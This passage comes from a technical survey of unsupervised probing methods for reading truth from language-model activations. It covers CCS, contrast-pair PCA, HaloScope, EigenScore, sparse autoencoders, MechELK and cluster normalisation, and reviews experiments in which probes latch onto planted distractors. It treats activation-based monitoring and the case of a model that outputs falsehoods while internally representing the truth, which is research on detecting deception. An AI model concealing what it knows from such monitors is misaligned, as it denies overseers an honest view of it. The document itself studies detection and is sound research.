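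This weakness matters because reading activations at the full stop keeps the identity of the answer word out of the comparison. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured the effect on six small models, using pairs that end in different content words, such as "star" and "planet". Without a full stop, the first component on the embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.534 instead of 0.5, before the model had computed anything.

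The eigenproblem methods matched CCS's performance. Where CCS's results depended on its starting point, the eigenproblem methods mostly scored between its worst and best runs, so their main advantage is reliability.

EleutherAI's results suggest the opposite. In VINC-S, the difference form is the negation consistency term alone, and that term made results on the quirky models worse when averaged over layers. The two sets of results are hard to compare because Schouten and Bloem used one layer of one ordinary model, while EleutherAI averaged over all layers of models trained to make errors, including layers with little information about truth. EleutherAI's effects were also small, whereas PCA's failures at the full stop were drastic. On balance, the evidence favours the difference form as protection against PCA's worst failures, but doesn't show that it is more accurate in general.

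### Reading truth and changing it

Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to separate the best direction for reading a feature from the direction in which activations move when the feature changes. Researchers often treat the two as one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern, following a distinction from neuroimaging.

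The pattern and the filter differ when another feature's direction is not at right angles to truth's. Suppose truth moves activations along the first axis, while the shared feature $s$ moves them diagonally. The Yes activation is then $(s + t, s)$ and the No activation $(s - t, s)$. Moving an activation along the pattern, $(1, 0)$, changes truth without changing $s$. But the first coordinate contains both truth and $s$, so reading truth requires subtracting the second coordinate from the first. This leaves $t$ for Yes and $-t$ for No, so the filter is $(1, -1)$, scaled to length one.

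With the earlier values of $t$ and $s$, contrast-pair PCA gives the pattern, the ratio form gives the filter, and the difference form gives $(0.97, -0.23)$, which lies between them. Using the sums of the pairs instead of their differences doesn't help, because $\mathrm{Var}(A+B)$ contains the same covariance with the opposite sign. The eigenvectors are therefore the same in reverse order, and neither eigenproblem can provide both directions.

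This hardly matters for answering yes-no questions, since $s$ cancels within each pair and all three directions give the right answer. It does matter for scoring a single statement, where the filter works better, and for intervening on the model, where the pattern works better. On real data, a method is not guaranteed to return exactly the filter or the pattern.

### What the eigenvalues reveal

An eigenproblem returns several directions, each with its own eigenvalue. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern on Amazon reviews, where CCS is reliable. On SNLI, where CCS depends heavily on its starting point, the eigenvalues were much closer together. In general, they were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Computing eigenvalues doesn't require labels, so researchers can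 use them to spot possible problems before they know how accurate the direction is.

On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. COPA gives a premise and asks which of two choices is its more likely cause or effect. The first direction got only 53%, so Schouten and Bloem read the questions with the most extreme scores and found that the direction tracked sentiment:

| Premise | More negative choice | Score | More positive choice | Score |
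|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.1 | I lit a candle. | −2.2 |
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.2 | His guests were gracious. | −2.3 |

If a high score means "true", the direction classifies the smoke alarm example correctly but the dinner example incorrectly. Scores were close to zero when both choices were fairly neutral.

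Sentiment passes the consistency test here because one choice is usually worse news than the other, so switching the answer from "choice 1" to "choice 2" reverses the sentiment as well as the truth value. In the example data, a sentiment coordinate of 3 or −3, with opposite signs in the two texts, would have an eigenvalue of 18, compared with 8 for truth. The numbers alone would not be enough for any method in this section to identify the smaller eigenvalue as the one for truth.

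On COPA, the second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, while the best of 30 CCS runs reached 68%. The dataset has only 500 questions, so this gap could easily be noise. The second component of ordinary contrast-pair PCA did just as well, at 71%, so the improvement came from considering directions beyond the first rather than from the eigenproblem itself. Recognising that the second direction tracks truth also requires labels or a careful reading of examples.

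A dominant first eigenvalue is a good sign because it shows that the pairs contain one main contrast, but that contrast could be something other than truth. Several directions can also be useful. Schouten and Bloem extended the difference form to four versions of each statement and found separate directions for truth and for whether a sentence is negated.

### Which method to try first

For unlabelled contrast pairs, the difference eigenproblem is a sensible first choice. It needs no restarts, matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and kept working on activations taken at the full stop, where PCA failed. Contrast-pair PCA is worth running too, since it uses the same covariance matrices and adds almost no computation. The choice between the two directions matters little if they rank the questions in nearly the same way. If they disagree, PCA has probably found a feature that varies a lot without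 being consistent, and truth may appear in its next few components.

It is worth checking the eigenvalues and reading the pairs with the most extreme scores before trusting the first direction. CCS is then most useful as a comparison. The ratio form is better suited to cases with many more texts than dimensions.

It also helps to start with one kind of question. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first component reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs about well-known facts, compared with 0.989 for a supervised probe. On a mixture of two very different datasets, the first component reached only 0.638, while the probe still reached 0.841. A probe trained with labels can combine several directions, whereas the first component is a single direction that has to fit all the material.

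Choosing the best of many layers makes any of these methods look better than it is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured this effect by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within pairs and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. For the well-known facts, the random labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588 instead of 0.5. A score of 0.6 would therefore have meant very little, but the result with the real labels was far higher.

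If somebody can label a few dozen pairs, the difference in means is even simpler and probably better. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared it with PCA on pair differences in 102 combinations of concept and model. The two performed nearly equally in most cases, but PCA did much worse in the minority where variation between pairs overwhelmed the concept. The three-coordinate example is one of these cases. If every difference is taken as true minus false, the truth coordinate is always 4 and the independent coordinate averages zero. PCA still picks the independent coordinate, which has a variance of 50. But that coordinate's average over 50 labelled pairs would typically be only about 1 away from zero, so the difference in means would point mostly along the truth coordinate.

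## Finding features without contrast pairs

Many outputs have no clear opposite. "Who first started Tesla Motors?" has many wrong answers, and a summary can be accurate apart from one invented detail. Researchers can still form a contrast pair by treating a finished output as a claim and adding opposite verdicts to it, as Canavan and colleagues did with maths solutions. But this takes two extra texts per output, and it is awkward for outputs that are partly right. The methods below use activations from the model's own answers, or from any text.

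### Far from the average

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, try to detect hallucinations by learning from a collection of answers that nobody has checked:

1. Let the model answer many questions, and record the activation $h_i$ at the last token of each answer.
2. Subtract the average activation $\bar h$ and compute the leading singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$. For centred data, these are the principal components. Each has a singular value $\sigma_j$, which is larger the more the activations vary along $v_j$.
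3. Give each answer the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \left(v_j \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\right)^2.$$

4. Label answers above a threshold "false" and the rest "true", and train a small neural network on these guesses.
5. Score new answers with the network.

HaloScope differs from contrast-pair PCA mainly in the square in its formula. Contrast-pair PCA relies on true answers lying at one end of a direction and false ones at the other, whereas HaloScope relies on true answers lying near the average and hallucinations lying far from it on either side. Squaring avoids the sign ambiguity, but the method only works if hallucinations are a minority. Suppose that along $v_1$ the false answers all lie 10 units from the true ones. If 20% of answers are false, the average is 2 units from the true answers and 8 from the false ones, so the squared distances are 4 and 64. If half are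 false, both squared distances are 25 and the score can't separate the two groups. If 80% are false, the true answers get the higher score. Du and colleagues expect most answers to be true in practice, but that is least likely on hard questions, where a detector would be most useful.

On LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the AUROCs were:

| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
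| CCS, trained on the model's own answers | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, so it doesn't require activations. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a classifier trained with correct labels reached 0.81 on it. HaloScope came close to that score, although the test set had only about 200 questions. The results are also noisy. The AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.786 when the number of unlabelled answers increased from 500 to 512, and the twelve extra answers are very unlikely to explain that gain.

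Du and colleagues used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer, the number of components and the threshold. They could also have used these labels to train a probe directly or to take the difference in means, which already works well with fifty labels. They don't report comparing their method with either alternative, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled answers contribute.

### Spread over repeated answers

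A model that knows an answer should give much the same one every time, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, turn this idea into a measure called EigenScore. They sample $K = 10$ answers to a question, take the activation at the last token of each from the middle layer, and subtract from each activation the mean of its own entries. The products of these activations with each other form a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is

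$$E = \frac{1}{K} \log \det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, and $\alpha = 0.001$ prevents the logarithm of zero. For example, take two answers whose activations have length one. If they are identical, $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the score is $\frac{1}{2}(\log 2.001 + \log 0.001) = -3.1$. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0. A higher score means more varied answers and so a higher risk of hallucination.

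Comparing activations has an advantage over comparing words because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, compared with 0.75 on both for a measure of word overlap between the answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore.

Computing the score requires no labels because the layer and other settings are fixed in advance, but choosing a cut-off does require them. Chen and colleagues used labels to choose the cut-off when they reported accuracy on TruthfulQA.

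EigenScore's main weakness is that it measures certainty instead of truth. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times gets a low score. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping unusually large and small activation entries, but this added only about 0.01 to the AUROC. When Du and colleagues tested EigenScore on TruthfulQA, it got 0.52, barely better than guessing. It is therefore poorly suited to the central case of latent knowledge, in which a model consistently outputs something false although its activations represent the truth.

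### How both methods fared later

Testing a detector requires deciding which answers are correct. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, using measures including ROUGE, which measures overlap in word sequences. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with another language model's judgments, which matched human judgments much more closely. EigenScore's average AUROC over three datasets then fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on a Llama model and from 0.82 to 0.66 on a Mistral model.

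Answer length explains much of the drop. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Under ROUGE, answers of more than 100 tokens were counted as wrong almost regardless of their content, because the extra words dilute the overlap. A score that rises with length therefore appears to detect errors. When the prompts included worked examples, the average length of the sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.69 for EigenScore. On Llama, EigenScore was slightly ahead, with 0.75 compared with 0.72.

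Du and colleagues' appendix shows the same sensitivity. Their main results use BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. When they switched to ROUGE, EigenScore's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and HaloScope's fell from 0.79 to 0.74, which cut HaloScope's lead from 27 points to seven.

The broadest comparison comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets, with a language model as the judge. The AUROCs on question answering, averaged over datasets, were:

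| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| HaloScope | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a supervised probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity beat all three unsupervised methods on every model and requires almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues did not replicate the original setups exactly. By default, they averaged activations over the answer's tokens instead of using the last token, as HaloScope and EigenScore originally did, and they sampled five answers per question instead of ten. EigenScore also did better on some other tasks, such as code generation, where it scored 0.72 and 0.77 with the two Llama models, well above perplexity. Still, it is hard to recommend a method that loses most of its advantage when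 the models and settings change.

*OpenHalDet* reports a more encouraging result for MIND, which Li and colleagues classify as unsupervised. MIND scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on question answering, about as well as the supervised probe. However, Li and colleagues adapted some detectors to fit all the tasks, so it is worth checking where MIND's training signal came from before treating this as a success for learning without labels.

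### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder does this for activations, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few may be active at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of $f$ shows how strongly a feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

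$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and the directions have length one. The dictionary is usually much wider than the activation. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 entries.

To see the effect of the penalty, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total activity of 7. It is also 5 times the third, with a total activity of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the second, which uses only one feature. If that feature matches a concept people recognise, the activation becomes easier to interpret.

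The loss depends only on activations, so training requires no labels or contrast pairs, but it produces thousands of unnamed features. People or another language model name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Finding a truth feature would normally require labels, because it involves comparing the features' activity on statements known to be true or false. The dictionary may also lack a truth feature, because the reconstruction term, like PCA, favors directions that account for a lot of variation, and truth might account for little. It might also split truth into narrower features, such as one for correct sums and another for correct geography.

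Tests in 2025 gave little reason to prefer features from sparse autoencoders over ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in conditions where a dictionary of meaningful features should help, including when labels were scarce or wrong and when the domain changed. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on practical problems.

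Both methods used labels in these tests, so the tests didn't measure how well people can find a truth feature without labels. But if the dictionary rarely helps when people use labels to choose the features, it seems unlikely to help more when they have to choose them by reading examples.

### MechELK and the problem of the known answer

MechELK combines a sparse autoencoder with a check on whether the model uses the features it finds. For each question, it works in three stages:

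1. **Locate.** Run the question with the correct answer and with each wrong answer, and keep the features whose activity differs most. Choose the layer at which copying the activation from the correct-answer text into the bare question most increases the probability of the correct answer.
2. **Verify.** Push the activation a little way along each feature's direction and back, and keep the features that raise the probability of the correct answer by enough.
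3. **Elicit.** Add a weighted sum of these directions to the activation and read off the model's answer.

Causal verification is a sensible idea, but every stage depends on the correct answer. Locate and Verify take it as an input, and Elicit pushes the model towards it and counts how often the model gives it. Success may therefore show only that the model can be steered. A simple control would be to run the procedure with a wrong answer marked as correct. If the model then gave the wrong answer just as often, the accuracy would not be evidence of knowledge. Park and colleagues report no such control. Their formal argument has a similar gap, because they infer from a small rise in the correct answer's probability that a stronger push will make it the most likely answer.

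The reported numbers are also unreliable. Park and colleagues give average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but their main results table averages 83.4% and 74.0%. They also credit CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues. In the same table, a probe on sparse features beats an ordinary probe by about seven points. This contradicts the 2025 tests, but the paper's errors make the result weak evidence.

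Even a corrected MechELK would still need contrast pairs, since it compares texts that give different answers to the same question. A version without labels could treat each candidate answer as correct in turn and check which one the features support most. That would be a different method, but worth testing.

### Describing activations in words

One can train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, without searching for a particular feature. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites two such tools, LatentQA and activation oracles. They are trained on activations paired with questions and answers about the text that produced them, such as what instruction it contained. Whoever wrote the text knows these answers, so nobody has to label statements as true or false. However, the trained model may recover a statement from the activations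 and then classify it as true or false using what it learned in its own training, in which case its answer would reveal nothing about what the first model represents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models fully to safety work with nearer-term uses. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

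### What replaces the opposite answer

A contrast pair holds the question constant and guarantees that exactly one of its two texts is true. EigenScore also holds the question constant, since it compares answers to a single question, but it replaces the guarantee with the assumption that wrong answers vary more than right ones. HaloScope does neither, and relies on the assumption that false answers are rare and far from the average, although a true answer on an unusual topic could be just as far away. Using sparse autoencoders means assuming that truth is one of the features needed to rebuild an activation from a small number of features, and that somebody can recognise it. Using tools that describe activations means assuming that a decoder which answers accurately about known texts will also do so when nobody can check.

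EigenScore's assumption is the easiest to test beforehand, since a few questions with known answers will show whether the model repeats its mistakes. Testing HaloScope's assumption requires an estimate of how often the model is wrong. Perplexity and answer length are essential baselines for both methods. If a hundred labelled answers are already available, an ordinary probe is the safer choice.

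## When the direction found is not knowledge

CCS looks for a feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of a contrast pair, but features other than truth can do this too. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any division of questions into two groups can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. It also reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found an irrelevant word or a fictional character's opinion instead of the right answer. The researchers had planted these distractors, so they knew what to look for. On COPA, however, a direction tracked sentiment by accident.

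### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. The first theorem states that some probe has zero loss and gives exactly the answers of $h$. The probe is

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

Substituting these values into the two parts of the loss and into the averaged answer gives

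$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + (1 - (1 - h))\right] = h.$$

The confidence loss is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The proof doesn't depend on what $h$ means. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the letter-counting probe answers "Yes" to both and has zero loss.

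The second theorem starts from any existing probe $p$, however imperfect, and any set of target answers $g$. It constructs a new probe with the same loss as $p$ and the answers of $g$:

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a,$$

where $f_p$ is 1 if the old probe answers "Yes" and 0 otherwise. When $a$ and $b$ are both 0 or 1, $a \oplus b$ is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The bracket is therefore 1 wherever the old answer differs from the target, and there the formula replaces both probabilities with one minus themselves.

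For example, it turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8). The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from one, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss also stays at 0.01, because it uses the same four numbers before and after. But the averaged answer falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The theorem would fail with the original confidence loss, which would drop from 0.04 to 0.01.

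Neither theorem shows that CCS fails in practice. The probes in the proofs can compute any function of a question, but a CCS probe is linear, and a model's activations may have no direction that represents the number of letters. Even if a linear probe could express some irrelevant feature, training might not find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but think the burden of proof is on those who defend CCS, since nobody has shown why linear probes should find knowledge and few other things.

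Requiring the probe to be linear also does little to restrict which answers it can give to the training questions. With 500 contrast pairs and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any set of answers that includes both "Yes" and "No". Most such probes would be useless on new questions, but one that tracks a feature the model represents for every question, such as its topic, could generalise as well as one that tracks truth. If CCS finds truth, the loss alone can't be the reason. The result also depends on which features are prominent in the activations, which has to be determined by experiment.

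### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model. They compared CCS, contrast-pair PCA and k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters (two in this case). They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run. As usual, they used labels to decide which end of a direction meant "true".

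The simplest experiment added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a pair for a random half of the film reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. For example, one text might end "the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana" and the other "the sentiment of this example is negative. Banana".

On Chinchilla, all three methods did well with the ordinary prompts. With the inserted words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. The CCS runs, which differed only in their starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number predicted the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

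The model's activations still contained information about the sentiment of the reviews. A plot of their first three principal components showed a grouping by sentiment, though it was less prominent than the grouping by word. The test is also unusually severe because the methods read the last token, which here was part of the distractor.

Results on other data were more mixed. On Chinchilla's activations for DBpedia, a set of topic questions, the right choice remained the most prominent feature, followed by the inserted word. PCA and k-means therefore still worked, while CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. The inserted word had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, although some of its CCS probes still learned the word. On T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance on DBpedia even though a supervised probe could solve the task, so the truth was evidently present in the activations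 but not prominent enough for these methods to find.

### Why the inserted word does not cancel

Both texts of a pair contain "Banana", so subtracting one activation from the other ought to remove it. The result makes sense if the model also represents a combination of the inserted word and the answer word:

| Inserted word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 |
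| Shed | −1 | 1 |

This combination is an exclusive or, written with 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. It changes sign within every pair, as truth does. Among the texts with "positive", it is 1 for half and −1 for the other half, so its average is zero and centring does not change it. A probe that finds it will give one answer to every Banana question and the opposite answer to every Shed question.

Truth has the same structure. Whether "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true depends on the combination of the correct answer and the answer given. A normalisation step that removed every combination involving the answer word would therefore also remove truth.

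*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) gives evidence that models represent even combinations of features that seem useless, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". Marks doubted this and set out to disprove it. The test used statements about cities, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", some with "not" and some without. On Llama-2-13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After the negated and plain statements were centred separately, a linear probe could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the combination. A version with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave the same result.

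Marks also repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights. The probe then did no better than the 75% it could get by checking whether at least one of the two words was present. The combinations therefore come from what the model has learned rather than from the number of dimensions alone. It is unclear why the model learns them. Commenters on the post suggested that they might be useful to later layers, or that the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the combination.

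In Marks's data, the combination of "Alice" and "not" was much less prominent than either word, and appeared only from about the sixth principal component. Most combinations are probably too weak to be found instead of truth. But centring removes the answer word and subtraction removes the inserted word, which can move a combination of the two up the ranking.

The two-coordinate example from earlier shows how strong it needs to be. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with "Banana" and −1 for questions with "Shed", with no relation to truth. Now add a coordinate that is $3h$ in the Yes text and $-3h$ in the No text:

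| Coordinate | Var(A − B) | −2 Cov(A, B) | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Inserted word combined with answer | 36 | 18 | 2 |

Contrast-pair PCA selects a direction by the first column and Schouten and Bloem's difference eigenproblem by the second, so both select the inserted word. The ratio form cannot distinguish the two coordinates, because both are perfectly consistent. If the new coordinate were $h$ instead of $3h$, its values in the two columns would be 4 and 2, and PCA and the difference eigenproblem would select truth instead.

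The CCS loss is also lower for the inserted word than for truth when the weights have length one. The truth coordinate gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a loss of 0.014, while the inserted word gives 0.95 and 0.05 and a loss of 0.002. If the weights can grow, both losses approach zero, and the starting point may determine which feature a run ends up with. This could explain why Chinchilla's CCS runs split into two groups. It also means keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, wouldn't reliably select truth.

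### Alice's opinions

Another experiment tested the effect of somebody's opinion, which is more common in real questions than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review was followed by a randomly chosen opinion attributed to Alice, either that it was positive or that it was negative. Next came a request for the reader's view, and the prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

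On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time the CCS runs agreed with one another. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same problem at every layer they tried, and a similar pattern in most combinations of model and dataset. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to cause the problem in Chinchilla and T5-11B. It took several in T5-FLAN-XXL, which suggests that instruction tuning makes a model somewhat less susceptible to it.

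As a footnote in the paper points out, the probes might only be detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, rather than what Alice believes. A probe could also be tracking how expected the last word is, because the prompt says that people always copy Alice, which makes her opinion the most likely ending.

Two changes to the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The first is to report that Alice walked out after ten minutes, which would convey her opinion without using either answer word. The second is to add to half of the prompts that the speaker always contradicts Alice, which would make the matching word the unexpected one in those prompts.

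A subtler experiment left out the stated opinion. Chinchilla received three worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a short text, followed by a new text and her choice, "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". In one version, she was always right in the examples. In the other, she gave the wrong topic whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism. Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the texts on other topics to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so they could see whether a probe was systematically wrong about companies.

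With the anti-capitalist Alice, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies but did relatively well on other texts. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. A match between two words cannot explain the CCS errors, because Alice had not yet said anything about the new text. The probes may not have captured her beliefs, though, since a direction that combines the correct choice with whether the text is about a company would produce the same answers.

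This result has not been reproduced on smaller models. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed mostly to have learned to distinguish companies from other topics, and on T5-FLAN-XXL accuracy stayed high throughout. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried. With Mistral-7B, no CCS probe tracked Alice's attitude. The researchers suspect that a model with 7 billion parameters represents her attitude less clearly than one with 70 billion.

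Alice's bias did affect Mistral's own answers, whose accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. Contrast-pair PCA still got all of these texts right, which shows that a direction can track the right answer when the likely continuation is wrong. This isn't evidence of concealed knowledge, since predicting a wrong answer from Alice is the correct way to continue the text.

### Changing the instructions

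Prompt wording can change the result even without a planted distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A "literal" prompt first told the model to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. A "professor" prompt said that a Professor Smith had been given those same instructions.

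On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. Since the literal prompt also helped, the improvement did not depend on the professor. The differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects truth. That is too quick, because the instructions might lead the model to assess the answer more carefully, leaving more information for any method to find. Laurito and colleagues provide a better test. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their own results on it varied too much to interpret, so they switched to CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. Accuracies on Mistral-7B were:

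| | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so a linear probe could extract as much information about truth with the default prompt as with the others. The instructions seem to have made that information more prominent, which helped only the methods that rely on prominence. Without labels, though, a user could not tell which prompt had produced the better answers.

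### Do CCS and PCA find the same feature?

CCS looks for consistency and PCA for variance, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. They took this as support for the view that the consistency condition does little, rather than as evidence that both methods had found something special, such as truth.

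If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make errors independently, they agree on a fraction $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, that is 74%. But agreement above this level is weak evidence, because two methods that both track truth will tend to fail on the same difficult questions, and so agree more often than the formula predicts. The planted distractors are more informative, because both methods made the same specific mistake on them.

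### Are there only a few rivals to truth?

Burns expected rival features but thought there would be few of them. A model that predicts text might benefit from tracking whether a claim is true and whether a person would believe it. It would gain little from constantly tracking what a specific person, such as Bill Gates, thinks of every claim, unless the prompt mentioned them. If there are only a few such features, researchers could find one low-loss direction, look for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a short list. A little extra information would then be enough to identify the model's own view.

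The search is feasible. In the example above, truth is the second direction that the difference eigenproblem returns. It is less certain that the list of directions would be short. If a model combines the answer word with each of a thousand other features, a thousand directions change sign within every pair. In the discussion of the XOR results, Marks thought that features such as "true according to Alice" might be manageable, but that arbitrary combinations would not be unless they were too weak to matter.

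Farquhar and colleagues suspect that there are many alternatives to the model's own knowledge, even counting only sensible ones. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. A very capable model might also represent a system almost identical to itself that is wrong about the claim in question, because imagining being wrong is useful for reasoning. Each of these viewpoints could be as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues also see no obvious way to tell which candidate on a list is the model's own knowledge, or whether the list includes it.

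Farquhar and colleagues have little direct evidence for this part of their argument. They built a dataset of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would predict those beliefs. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent, possibly because the model was too weak, the code had a bug, or the probes failed to generalise. The experiment lowered the team's confidence in their hypothesis, but most members still gave it a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%.

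They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to contribute directly to strategies for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. For unsupervised consistency methods in general, their figure was 70%. They named three things that would change their minds:

- evidence from a model's internal mechanisms that it encodes its own knowledge differently from a simulated character's;
- a loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge;
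- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features found.

VINC-S and the contrastive eigenproblems provide none of these. They improve the search for consistent or prominent directions, but a direction that represents a character's beliefs can also be consistent and prominent.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues address the more tractable problem of distractors such as inserted words and stated opinions. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes how researchers prepare the activations:

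1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without being told how many to expect, and set the minimum cluster size to five.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the Yes activations, and do the same separately for the No activations.
4. Fit CCS, PCA or another method to the result.

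Averaging a question's two texts removes truth from the clustering step, because in the example the truth coordinate is $t$ in one text and $-t$ in the other. The inserted word appears in both texts, so it remains in the average and the algorithm can separate Banana questions from Shed questions. Within the Banana cluster, the troublesome coordinate is 3 in every Yes text and −3 in every No text, so centring reduces it to zero. Centring over the whole dataset could not do this, because the coordinate's average there was already zero. Truth still varies within the cluster as long as the cluster includes questions with each answer.

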